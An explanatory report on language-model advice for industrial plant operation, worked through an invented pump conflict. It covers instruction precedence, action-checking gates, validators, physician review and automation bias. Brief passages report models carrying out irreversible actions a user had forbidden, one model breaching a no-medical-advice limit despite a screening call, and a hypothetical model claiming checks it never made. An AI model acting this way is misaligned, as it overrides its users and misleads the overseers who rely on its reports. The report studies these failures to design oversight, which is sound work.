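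Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench from existing datasets to test how well models detect such conflicts. It contains 2,293 claims with accompanying documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90.1% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in 2.3% of the claims without one. Of 50 sampled errors, 28 were due to faulty labels, so the model's true performance may be slightly better.

Models did far worse on the clinical guidelines. Of the 97 conflicting pairs in Xie and Du's test, GPT-5 found 18 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 14, while the pipeline with the logic solver found about 90%. The comparison favours the pipeline because the researchers built the test from the pipeline's own output, checked by experts, so the test leaves out any conflicts the pipeline missed. Still, the gap between the models' results on the two tests is large. Newer models may explain some of it, but the tasks also differ.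 Many ConflictBench items contain a direct contradiction, such as two founding years for one university. Finding a conflict in the guidelines requires working out that one patient can meet two different conditions. The P-12 conflict is of the second type.

Asking for balance in the prompt changes little. Liu and colleagues had three models write reports on 100 controversial topics from conflicting web pages, with no special instruction, a brief request to hedge, or detailed rules on attribution and disagreement. The table gives the share of claims that some documents supported and others contradicted (CS-C):

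| Model | No instruction | Brief request | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The metric may understate the improvement. If the software splits a balanced sentence into "A reports X" and "B reports Y", each half can count as a contested claim, even though a plant would want this kind of attribution. A buyer should read some of the answers before relying on the score.

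Telling the model about specific conflicts worked better than a general instruction to weigh the evidence. On two-choice questions about common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 84.9% with ordinary search results and 86.8% with the general instruction. It scored 89.0% when it tried again after receiving the conflicts that ConflictScore had found in its first answer. The second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. The method gives every document equal weight, so the collection must exclude withdrawn revisions.

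### When one instruction forbids what another requires

Some AI agents work from two sets of instructions, a memory of the user's preferences and "skill" files with the developer's procedures. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) reports 1,383 runs of three open models on 52 scenarios in which the two contradict each other. In 13 of the scenarios, one source forbids an action that the other requires. For example, the memory might forbid database migrations without approval, while the skill file calls for an immediate migration.

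Given the same instructions in these permission conflicts, Llama 3.3 70B followed the skill file in 97% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%. In disputes over facts and procedures, all three models followed the skill file more often when it appeared closer to the task in the prompt. Plant operators wouldn't want the answer on P-12 to depend on whether TI-31 came before or after OP-114 in the prompt.

Pandey then added a sentence giving the skill files absolute precedence. The two stronger models followed this rule more often, but still ignored it in up to 17% of runs, depending on the type of conflict. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, followed it in only 41% of factual conflicts. The added sentence also led GPT-OSS-20B to follow the skill file in 90% of permission conflicts, up from 28%, and so to carry out irreversible actions that the user had forbidden. A developer who added the sentence to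 resolve a conflict over server addresses could remove a safety limit without noticing.

The model did not mention the contradiction in 89% of all runs. Many of these runs contained only a tool command, with no text where the model could have mentioned it. But 70% of the responses with text did not mention it either. One person wrote all the scenarios and none of the models is a leading one, so the percentages may not hold for other scenarios or models. The paper also cites a test with up to 12 ranked levels of instruction, on which the best of ten frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7%. This low score is a good reason to apply precedence in code rather than in the prompt.

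Pandey argues that the restrictive instruction is the safer default when the other requires an irreversible action, because people can usually recover from a delay. This is sensible for deleting accounts or sending emails, but it doesn't help with a pump that is already running, since waiting wears the seal and stopping the pump also has consequences.

### A procedure, worked on P-12

1. *Search for the second source.* A similarity search may miss TI-31, so the system adds everything the register links to OP-114 and every other document in force that covers P-12 or P-13. It also searches for the opposite action, so a question about stopping P-12 triggers a search for reasons to keep it running. Finally, it limits how many passages one document can contribute, so that a long procedure doesn't crowd out a one-page instruction.

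2. *Compare the passages in pairs.* Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, describe a method for medical abstracts. A program picks out sentences from two abstracts with a similarity of at least 0.75, and a classifier estimates the probability that they contradict each other. The highest probability becomes the score for the pair. For P-12 this method could fail twice. Step 4.2 and TI-31 may not be similar enough to reach the classifier, and they contradict each other only when the pressure is below 3.0 bar. The comparison needs the conditions, the actions and the current readings.

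3. *Classify the disagreement.* Code checks the dates, scopes and exceptions. Revision 8 and TI-31 are both in force, both cover P-12, and neither contains an exception for the other. With the pressure at 2.6 bar and P-13 under repair, both conditions hold and no available action obeys both instructions.

4. *Apply the written order of precedence.* The plant's management approves this order in advance, and code goes through it from the top.

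| Rule | Result for P-12 |
|---|---|
| A licence condition overrides a plant document | No licence condition applies |
| An instruction that names a step and changes it overrides that step | TI-31 names no step |
| An exception overrides its rule while its condition holds | No exception applies |
| A company standard overrides a local procedure unless it permits the deviation | No standard applies |
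| In all other cases, a named person decides | The shift supervisor decides |

5. *Show both passages and name the person who may decide.* The operator reads:

> Two instructions in force conflict. Seal water on P-12 is at 2.6 bar.
> OP-114, revision 8, steps 4.2 and 4.5, requires P-12 to be stopped below 3.0 bar and P-13 to be started first.
> TI-31 requires P-12 to keep running because P-13 is out for repair.
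> No approved rule sets which instruction takes precedence. Call the shift supervisor now. The duty engineer can advise.

The second step depends on turning prose into conditions and actions, which is hard to automate. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a system for conflicting Chinese and English documents that extracts claims from each document separately and then groups them with ordinary code. The system did better than a single model call on text written from templates, but worse on more natural text. A version with perfect extraction made no errors on either kind of text, so the system's errors came from extraction. In Xie and Du's study, only 80.1% of 565 automatically translated rules matched the original exactly. The most common error was leaving out information from a heading, so that, for example, a recommendation from a section on diabetes no longer mentioned diabetes.

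When a plant approves a procedure, the procedure's owner can check the condition and action for each step and store them in the register, so that the plant doesn't have to extract the conditions again for every question. The entry for step 4.2 would be one line, "if seal water on P-12 is below 3.0 bar, stop P-12". This is probably worth the effort for operating limits and prohibitions, though perhaps not for every sentence in a manual.

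The rule about changed steps needs the same care. If the register records only that TI-31 modifies OP-114 as a whole, code can use that entry to retrieve the two together, but not to determine that TI-31 suspends the pressure limit. The maintenance manager wrote TI-31 to keep the plant cooled during a repair and may never have considered low seal-water pressure.

The plant also has to decide in advance who settles such cases. The head of operations owns OP-114 and the maintenance manager owns TI-31, so neither has authority over both documents, and at night both may be at home. The invented plant's order of precedence therefore lets the shift supervisor make a temporary decision.

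The supervisor asks the duty engineer how quickly the seal could fail at 2.6 bar and how long the plant can do without cooling. The engineer expects the seal to last for some hours but the plant to overheat within minutes, so the supervisor keeps P-12 running and signs a temporary deviation from step 4.2, with a new minimum pressure and an expiry time. This differs from following TI-31, which sets no minimum pressure. If the engineer had answered differently, the supervisor might have shut down the equipment that P-12 cools and then stopped the pump.

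The two owners still have to correct the documents, or the next supervisor will face the same conflict. OP-114 needs a step for low pressure when P-13 is unavailable, and TI-31 needs to state what happens to the limit during the repair.

### Too many warnings

Showing every disagreement could give operators so many warnings that they stop reading them. This is a serious objection, because even a low error rate can produce many false warnings. Ten passages form 45 pairs. If a checker wrongly flagged 2.3% of pairs, the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash on ConflictBench, and its errors were independent, it would give a warning on 64% of questions without a conflict. In tests by Cattan and colleagues, asking models to look for conflicts also made their responses to questions without a conflict slightly less appropriate, and the models often hedged where a plain answer was right.

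A system can give fewer warnings by keeping a list of known conflicts. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) does this for ME/CFS, also known as chronic fatigue syndrome. Britain's guideline body, NICE, advises against two treatments that earlier guidance had supported, while a German institute reports a short-term benefit from one of them. The system's list, maintained by hand, covers four such disputes. If a question contains a listed phrase and the retrieved guidelines disagree, code instructs the model to present both positions with their sources. For other questions, the system ranks the disputed passages lower.

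On questions about guideline conflicts, this system scored 92.5%, against 86.2% for a version without the conflict adjustments and 87.6% for the underlying model, Grok-4.20. A small language model assigned these scores. On the whole benchmark, human raters gave the full system 93.6% and Grok-4.20 alone 94.1%, so the benefit is uncertain. Ranking disputed passages lower is also risky, because the system may hide TI-31 when it matters if the operator's wording isn't on the list. A plant should trigger the warning based on the equipment and its current state, not the wording of the question.

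Ranking conflicts by consequence is a better answer to the objection. The plant can assign each one to a level:

- If both conditions hold now and the choice affects safety equipment, the warning comes before the answer.
- If both conditions hold but little depends on the choice, as with two part numbers for the same gasket, a line below the answer is enough.
- If the conditions don't currently overlap, only the document owners receive a report.

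The last level should remove most of the warnings. Xie and Du's 2,442 overlapping pairs are too many for a doctor to review, but only the few that match the patient's conditions matter during a consultation. Comparing only instructions about the same equipment also reduces false warnings. If four of the ten passages give instructions about P-12, there are six pairs to compare instead of 45, and the chance of a false warning falls from 64% to 13% under the same assumptions.

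Engineers can mark safety equipment in the register, and code can read that mark, so the levels shouldn't depend on the model's impression of what is serious. A conflict may still get the wrong level, so the operator should be able to open the full list of conflicts for P-12. Reports to owners also need a deadline, because a conflict that is harmless today can become urgent when a pump fails.

The best time to run the comparison is before a new document takes effect. If the maintenance manager had run it while drafting TI-31, the comparison would have flagged steps 4.2 and 4.5 of OP-114. The pressure was still normal then, and the two owners could have agreed on a minimum so that no supervisor had to decide during the shift.

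## Candidate plans and the checks they must pass

Once the operator knows that step 4.2 and TI-31 conflict, somebody still has to propose what to do about P-12. A language model can draft a candidate plan, but this is more demanding than answering a question. An answer about the stop limit only has to match one step of OP-114, whereas a plan combines facts about the plant with an order of steps, a person who has authority for each step, and a prediction of what the equipment will do. A plan can be wrong even when each part is right. For example, "stop P-12, then start P-13" contains both actions from OP-114, but in an order that interrupts the cooling.

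### A right diagnosis and a wrong action

Suppose the seal-water pressure is falling because a supply valve is sticking. The system may or may not find that cause, and the action it proposes may or may not be acceptable:

| Diagnosis | Unacceptable action | Acceptable action |
|---|---|---|
| Right: the supply valve is sticking | "Stop P-12 now" | "Watch the pressure and call the shift supervisor" |
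| Wrong: the sensor has drifted | "Ignore the reading" | "Read the gauge at the pump and call the shift supervisor" |

A correct diagnosis with an unacceptable action is probably the hardest combination to notice, because an operator who confirms that the valve is sticking has a reason to trust the recommended action too. A wrong diagnosis does less harm when the action is cautious. If the model wrongly blames the sensor but recommends checking the gauge at the pump, the operator will find that the gauge also shows 2.6 bar and learn that the sensor works.

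*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate a model's recommended action separately from its diagnosis. In the paper's example of a reactor that loses cooling, a model may identify the fault but still recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow measurement or comes after the reactor has crossed a safety limit.

Models have made this kind of error in tests. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) had language models respond to faults in a simulated mixing plant. Monitoring software identified each fault for the models, so they didn't have to diagnose it. When the main pump was degraded, GPT-4o-mini switched on all the equipment it needed but often switched on the degraded pump too. Of its 184 switch-on commands, 71 were wrong.

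### The plan as a record

A plan in ordinary prose can leave out who has to approve a step, and the reader may not notice. ADMITBench therefore converts each proposal into a record with fixed fields. These are the main ones, filled in for two proposals about P-12:

| Field | "Stop P-12 now" | "Read the gauge at the pump and call the shift supervisor" |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Stop P-12 | Read the gauge, report to the supervisor |
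| Diagnosis | Supply valve sticking | Supply fault or sensor drift |
| Evidence | Reading of 2.6 bar; step 4.2 | Reading of 2.6 bar; steps 4.2 and 4.5; TI-31 |
| Checks done | Pressure trend | Pressure trend; status of P-13 |
| Authority | Operator | Operator for the gauge, supervisor for the decision |
| Uncertainty | 5% | Nobody has compared the gauge since 11:30 |
| Way back | Restart P-12 | Nothing to undo |

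Code can reject a record with an empty field. It should also compare the contents with the plant's own data, because a model can write "P-13 available" under "checks done" without having checked. Misra and colleagues similarly argue that trust in evidence should depend on its source, not on the model's description of it. The "way back" field needs a similar check because an operator can restart P-12, but the plant may have overheated by then.

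### How ADMITBench judges a record

ADMITBench is a draft white paper with public software, released in August 2026. Its tests use plant profiles, which are sets of files that describe a plant's equipment, procedures, hazards and test cases. The profile and the test set-up also fix how much authority the system has:

- At A0 (advisory), it may explain, recommend checks and suggest that someone more senior decides. It can't issue a direct change to the plant as an instruction to carry out.
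- At A1 (supervised), it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, provided that the preconditions in the procedure hold.
- At A2 (constrained autonomous), it may propose actions from a predefined set within fixed operating limits.

Authority can shrink during an event, for instance when a sensor becomes unreliable, but a claim in the model's output that the situation requires more authority can't expand it.

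The record then has to pass five gates, T0 to T4. The table runs both pump proposals through them at level A0, with a profile that the invented plant's engineers might write:

| Gate | What it checks | "Stop P-12 now" | "Read the gauge and call" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and its identifiers exist | Pass | Pass |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state | Pass | Pass |
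| T2 | The record addresses the hazard that matters, or hands the decision up | Fail: ignores the loss of cooling | Pass |
| T3 | Authority, procedure and preconditions allow the action | Fail: exceeds A0, and P-13 can't start first | Pass |
| T4 | The consequences stay acceptable over a set period | Fail: the plant overheats within minutes | Pass: the seal should last for hours |

The report on "stop P-12 now" lists T2 as the first failure and also lists T3 and T4. Without the last two, a reader might add a sentence about cooling and think the plan was fixed. Raising the system's authority to A1 wouldn't make the plan pass either, because P-13 would still be out for repair.

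Calling the supervisor passes T4 only because the seal doesn't need immediate action. If the pressure were falling fast enough for the seal to fail within two minutes, the call could come too late, and the gate should reject it. The profile sets the period that T4 covers, so the system can't make a plan look safe by predicting only the next thirty seconds.

A record that passes every gate gets a score for quality. T5 measures how useful the action is compared with other acceptable actions. "Call the supervisor" alone would also pass the gates, but T5 might prefer the version that includes the gauge, because the supervisor then has a confirmed number. T6 records whether a reviewer could reconstruct the verdict, and it doesn't affect the score. If $s_1$ to $s_5$ are the scores for T1 to T5, each between 0 and 1, the total is

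$$A=\begin{cases}\text{None} & \text{if any of T0 to T4 fails}\\ 0.15s_1+0.15s_2+0.20s_3+0.30s_4+0.20s_5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Without the gates, high scores on other criteria could offset a forbidden action. A plan that exceeds its authority ($s_3=0$) but is perfect on every other criterion would score 0.80, ahead of a permitted plan that scores 0.75 on every criterion.

Giving failed plans a zero would rank them last, but an average could still hide them. A system with nine plans at 0.90 and one forbidden plan would average 0.81 and rank above a system with ten permitted plans at 0.80. Marking the forbidden plan "None" gives it no score, but the average over the other nine then rises to 0.90, so the rule only works if the number of failed plans appears next to the average. Misra and colleagues ask for these counts and treat the total as secondary.

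Ordinary code, not a language model, applies the gates, so the same record always gets the same verdict under the same profile and settings. The verdict can still be wrong, because the people who wrote the rules can make mistakes.

The ADMITBench white paper describes a method but reports no results for any model. Two of its four authors work for a company, Refiant, and the other two are at Imperial College London. Both plant profiles, one for a chemical reactor and one for a distillation column, come from the same project. All the test cases are public, so a developer could tune a system to them. The benchmark doesn't test how operators react to a plan. The planned next step is a profile for the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with several interacting units.

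In distillation case D03, the system lacks the authority to act and has to hand the decision to someone else. A system that always responded "call the supervisor" would get this case right, so the test set also needs enough cases in which caution is the wrong response, as it does for abstention.

### What a validator and a simulator catch

Some of the same researchers have measured how well models plan when software checks each proposal. Their designs go back to *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024). In the 2026 version, one model call chooses a recovery route and another turns it into commands or new settings. A simulator, called a digital twin, runs the commands from the current faulty state. A rule-based validator then checks the outcome against safety interlocks, operating limits and the time allowed for recovery. If the plan fails,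 the model receives the reason and tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional safety system takes over.

Vyas and colleagues ran each of eight simulated faults ten times with two small OpenAI models:

| Simulated fault | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant, degraded pump | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing plant, faulty sensor | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
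| Reactor, fouling that slows heat transfer | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Four other faults together | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

For the mixing plant, Vyas and colleagues report 51 successes in 60 runs for the older model and 60 in 60 for the other, but the five faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten runs probably had no fault, which would make the older model's success rate on faults 82% rather than 85%.

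Whether the validator's feedback helped depended on the model. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini always found acceptable settings, typically after about two retries. GPT-4o-mini never recovered when its first proposal failed. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had seen the same pattern when models planned routes through diagrams of permitted plant states. GPT-4o always found a valid route within five retries. A small Llama model found one in only 30% of the largest diagrams, mostly because it kept proposing routes that had just been rejected. A conventional search program would solve these puzzles every time, so they test the retry loop more than they show a need for language models.

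In the reactor tests, a run counted as a failure if the conventional fallback had to take over, even if the reactor stayed in operation. An operator would then have received no plan, which is much better than a bad one, but would have waited most of a minute to learn that none was coming.

The simulator is necessary because language models predict physical effects poorly. In a test with two small heaters, one model predicted that the temperature would rise by 3.7 degrees over 27 seconds, while the correct equations gave 0.5 degrees. Vyas and Mercangöz also found that a PID controller, the standard device for such jobs, held the temperature more accurately than the models.

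With their physical heaters, the models took 34 seconds on average to settle on an action, and the temperature kept changing in the meantime. Similarly, a plan made for P-12 at 2.6 bar may reach the operator after the pressure has fallen to 2.4 bar. The record should therefore include the readings it relies on and a time limit, and the code should repeat its checks when the operator accepts the plan.

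These systems do more than advise. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an action takes effect as soon as the validator accepts it. A plant can instead use the same checks and send the accepted plan to a person, in which case the validator only filters what that person sees.

### Safety rules in a separate index

A plan for repair work must also include the safety rules for the job, and an ordinary search may not retrieve them. Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues studied this problem for offshore wind turbine maintenance in *RAGuard* (2025). They wrote 100 questions and marked the technical passage each one needed and the relevant clauses from British regulations on work equipment and work at height.

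When a search chooses from technical manuals and safety rules together to fill ten places in the prompt, it ranks the manuals higher because their wording is closer to the question. The best ordinary search found the technical passage for 92.5% of the questions and a required safety clause for 9% at most. RAGuard keeps the safety rules in a separate index and reserves places for them, for instance five of the ten. For P-12, a question about freeing the supply valve would then also return the rules for isolating the line before anyone opens it.

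The reserved places helped a lot, but the size of the gain is unclear. Walker and colleagues' table of best settings shows a safety clause for 92% of the questions, but their trade-off chart shows about 52% for what seems to be the same method. Technical passages became harder to find because they had fewer places.

A plan needs every required clause, but RAGuard found them all for only 7% of the questions. In the other 93%, a model could write a section headed "Safety considerations" that cited a real regulation and still omitted a mandatory precaution. Walker and colleagues tested only the search, not the plans a model would write from the results. A plant could avoid much of the problem by linking rules to types of work in its register, so that any plan to open a pressurised line brings up the complete list of rules for that work.

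### Physicians who review a drafted plan

The closest evidence on how people review drafted plans comes from medicine. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. It is not allowed to give them individual medical advice, and a separate model call screens each reply for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, it writes a note with a diagnosis and a treatment plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician can read the full conversation, edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

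Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restriction. The reviewing physicians didn't know who had written each draft. Other physicians rated the results independently.

g-AMIE's notes put the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of scenarios, but their plans covered only 38.5% of the steps the scenarios called for. An automated rater produced both figures. The difference between them doesn't measure the gap between diagnosis and action, because naming one illness is easier to score than listing every step of its treatment. The two human groups showed the same pattern, putting the correct diagnosis first in 53.3% and 63.3% of scenarios but covering only about a third of the steps in their plans, so the difficulty isn't unique to language models.

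Reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, some after edits, but the independent physicians rated the reviewers' decisions as appropriate in only half of the cases. Their usual complaint was that the reviewer hadn't edited the notes properly. The edits improved the diagnosis in about 7% of scenarios and made it worse in about 22%, though the effect on the treatment plans was smaller.

Part of the explanation may be that g-AMIE's diagnoses left little room for improvement. But nearly all the messages were sent even though the plans could have been improved considerably. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of the quality of a plan or its review. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the arrangement doesn't match existing clinical practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. They also found that reviewing took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation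 by text, but the consultation time came from an earlier study.

It is hard to enforce a limit with another model call, as the screening of g-AMIE's replies shows. Raters found individual medical advice in 10% of its interviews, despite an instruction not to give any and a second check on every reply. For P-12, this is a reason to enforce level A0 by leaving out the connection to the pump rather than asking a model to watch for commands.

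*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE with real patients, who talked to it before an urgent-care appointment while a physician followed the conversation live by video and screen-sharing. All but 2% went on to their appointment, and clinicians rated the quality of the communication highly. The study suggests that live supervision is practical. Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches would require a different test, using plans with known errors.

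### Errors in the checks themselves

A checker can only apply the rules it has. If nobody had entered TI-31 in the plant profile and the simulator still treated P-13 as available, "start P-13, then stop P-12" would pass every check. The plan agrees with OP-114, and the operator would receive it with a record of successful checks, which would make it more convincing than an unchecked plan.

Simulators have the same limitation. Vyas and colleagues note that their simulator can test a plan only against faults that someone has already modelled. It can't reproduce new kinds of fault, which are the ones an operator most needs help with.

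An earlier system from the wind-turbine researchers shows how a list of dangers can fail. *SafeLLM* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to the hospital method of the same name, compared each response with a dictionary of unsafe sentences. ChatGPT-4 wrote the sentences, and nobody independently verified the labels. The dictionary grows when the filter detects an unsafe response and a person confirms it, so types of danger that the filter misses don't get added this way. Such a filter also can't judge "stop P-12", which is dangerous unless P-13 is running.

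Gaps in the rules matter more when retries are allowed, because each new bad plan is another chance for one to pass the checks. The same problem arises when an operator keeps rephrasing a question. The plant should log rejected plans as well, and show the reviewer how many came before the one on the screen.

Engineers can test the checker by taking a plan that experts have approved and introducing an error, such as reversing two steps, citing the wrong revision, removing a precondition or assigning a step to someone without the authority for it. The checker should reject each altered version and accept the original. Even if it rejects all of 60 altered plans, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5%. The test also covers only the kinds of error the engineers thought of, so someone who didn't write the checker's rules should choose the alterations.

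### One plan, several plans, or a critique

A plan can pass every check and still harm the decision by narrowing what the reader considers. If the system proposes to keep P-12 running and watch the pressure, the supervisor will probably think about how long to watch, and may never consider shutting down the equipment that P-12 cools and then stopping the pump. People tend to stay close to the first proposal they see, an effect called anchoring.

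None of these studies compares a single plan with the alternatives, so the choice has to rest on reasoning for now. A single plan is the quickest to read and works well for routine jobs that have an approved procedure. It is least suitable for a conflict like the one over P-12, where the supervisor has to choose which damage to risk.

Showing several plans makes that choice visible. For P-12, the system could offer two plans, either to keep it running with a minimum pressure or to shut down the cooled equipment first. The plans have to differ in substance. Three versions of "keep running" with different intervals between readings would give the supervisor more to read without adding a real choice, and all three would fail if the sensor were wrong. Ranking the plans also brings back much of the problem, because the top plan becomes the default. It helps to show rejected plans and why they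 were rejected, since an operator who knows OP-114 will think of stopping the pump anyway.

In a critique, the person writes the plan and the system looks for faults in it. The supervisor might write "keep P-12 running overnight and log the pressure every hour". The same gates can check this plan and flag that it lacks a minimum pressure, an expiry time and a signed deviation from step 4.2. The supervisor then weighs specific objections to their own plan, which may be an option the model would have left out.

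A critique requires someone with the time and skill to write a plan first. It is also more likely to reveal gaps in that plan than to lead to a better one, so a supervisor who never thought of shutting down the cooled equipment might only get an improved version of the wrong plan. When there is time, the plant could combine the two approaches by showing the system's alternatives after the supervisor has entered a plan. This is impossible with only minutes left, which is another reason to add the missing step for low pressure to OP-114 in advance.

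## When a person's judgement is independent of the model

A plan for P-12 takes effect once the shift supervisor signs it. The argument for confining language models to advice depends on the signature representing a judgement the supervisor could have reached without the model. But the signature looks the same whether the supervisor spent half an hour comparing OP-114 with TI-31 or clicked "accept" after five seconds.

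### Five conditions behind a signature

To judge independently, a person needs the power to refuse, evidence that didn't come through the model, time, skill, and freedom from any penalty for disagreeing. Suppose the system recommends keeping P-12 running overnight at 2.6 bar. In each of these cases the supervisor has signed, but one condition is missing:

| Missing condition | What happened | What would restore it |
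|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | The supervisor may accept the plan, but only the plant manager may reject it, and the manager is asleep | Authority to reject it on shift |
| Separate evidence | The supervisor read only the model's handover note, which omits the bearing missing from P-13 | The log, both documents and a reading from the gauge |
| Time | The documents take 20 minutes to read, and the screen allows two | A safe holding action while the supervisor reads |
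| Skill | The supervisor can't judge how long a seal lasts at 2.6 bar | A duty engineer on call |
| No penalty | A rejection needs a written report and lowers the supervisor's monthly score, while acceptance takes one click | The same paperwork for both |

One missing condition is enough to undermine the judgement. An experienced supervisor with plenty of time can still go wrong if the handover note is the only evidence. The supervisor also needs a way to open OP-114 and TI-31 outside the advisory system, because a faulty index would affect both the system's answer and the documents it links to.

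The penalty for disagreeing with the model is the easiest condition to overlook, because a workplace can discourage disagreement without forbidding it. If supervisors must file a report only when they disagree, a tired supervisor will probably go along with the model.

### Complacency and automation bias

Even when all five conditions hold, people tend to rely on machines too much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two forms of this problem. One is automation complacency, which means checking a machine too rarely. It occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. For example, an operator handling two alarms may stop checking the seal-water pressure because the system is monitoring it.

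Automation bias leads to two kinds of error when the machine's advice is imperfect. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, for example by stopping P-12 while P-13 is under repair. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an operator doesn't look for TI-31 because the system didn't mention it.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The bias also affected teams, so a second signature may add little if both people have seen the same recommendation.

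These findings suggest that the most common safeguard, an on-screen reminder to check the output, may work poorly. They also bear on the validation practices and training that Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) proposed in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* after identifying risks in how engineers work with language models. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that empirical research is still needed to show whether either is effective. Training on its own seems the less promising of the two.

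The 2010 review covers older decision aids, which mostly gave a warning or a short instruction. A language model also gives reasons in fluent prose. Those reasons could make a mistake easier to spot, or they could persuade the reader to accept it, so the older results aren't enough to establish how a language model affects a person's judgement.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team in Lahore tested the effect with language models in 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, one group of physicians received recommendations that contained errors and another received error-free ones, and both could choose whether to use them. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, all the physicians had first been trained in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.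 Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in graded the answers. Despite their training, the physicians who received the erroneous advice scored lower than the other group.

Both groups had a model's advice, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice. Part of the difference may come from correct recommendations helping the other group. The trial would have needed a third group, working without a model, to show whether wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice. People deciding whether to install a system in a plant need that comparison most.

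The same group tested a remedy a year later. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and unlike in the earlier trial, both groups received them. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

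Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be very small. Nobody in this trial received error-free advice, so Qazi and colleagues did not repeat the 2025 comparison, which still seems to lack an independent replication.

The traffic light helps people decide when to trust the model, but it doesn't make their judgement independent, because the warning comes from other models. If all three checking models used the same index, and it still contained revision 7 of OP-114, they could all give 2.5 bar and the operator would see a green light.

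Errors were also far more common in this trial than they should be in a working system. Someone who sees a mistake in every second case has much more reason to stay alert than an operator who has seen 200 correct answers in a row, so trials of this kind may underestimate how often people miss a rare error.

### How a model's list can narrow the search

Wrong advice at least gives the reader something to reject. In Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, the concern is a list of hazards that is correct but incomplete. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from such a list becomes less likely to find what it leaves out, and describes four mechanisms:

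- The list frames the problem. If it covers only mechanical faults in P-12, the engineer looks for more mechanical faults and may not think of conflicting instructions.
- Checking the listed items uses up effort that could have gone into searching for others.
- The engineer doubts a hazard that the model didn't mention and is more likely to drop it.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

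The model puts a number on each mechanism. Let $q_h$ be the share of hazards an engineer would find alone and $q_{AI}$ the share the language model finds. The factors $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$, each between 0 and 1, give the ability that remains after framing, checking, self-doubt and lost time. If one engineer reviews the model's list, the expected share of hazards found is

$$Q=q_{AI}+(1-q_{AI})\,\alpha\,\beta\,\eta\,\gamma\,q_h .$$

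The second term covers the hazards that the language model missed. Siddique sets $q_h=0.85$, $q_{AI}=0.65$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.3$, $\eta=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.6$. The engineer then finds only about 9% of what the language model missed, and the pair finds 68% of all hazards, compared with 85% for the engineer alone. Siddique compares this arrangement with three others:

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
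|---|---|
| The model drafts a list and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| The engineers do the analysis and the model formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, and a lead analyst merges the lists | 88% |
| One engineer writes a list and the model then looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique states that all of these percentages are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The largest loss, from 89% to 72%, comes from assuming that checking leaves engineers 30% of their effort for searching and that their chance of finding a hazard falls in proportion. An engineer who finds the obvious hazards in the first hour would lose much less.

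Siddique also gives 0.74 as the value of $q_{AI}$ at which reviewing the model's list is no worse than working alone, but the paper's own formula gives 0.84. The paper then compares three engineers and the model working separately with a single engineer reviewing the model's list. With three reviewers, the 68% rises to 73%. For one engineer and the model working separately, the formula gives 84%, slightly below the figure for the engineer alone. That can't be right, because the merged list contains everything the engineer found.

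Time pressure matters more than the table suggests. Siddique writes that schedule pressure also affects the engineer who works first, but leaves it out of the formula for that case. If this engineer loses the same 40% of ability, the result falls from 90% to 67%, about the same as for reviewing the model's list. Asking people to think first will achieve little if managers also give them less time to think.

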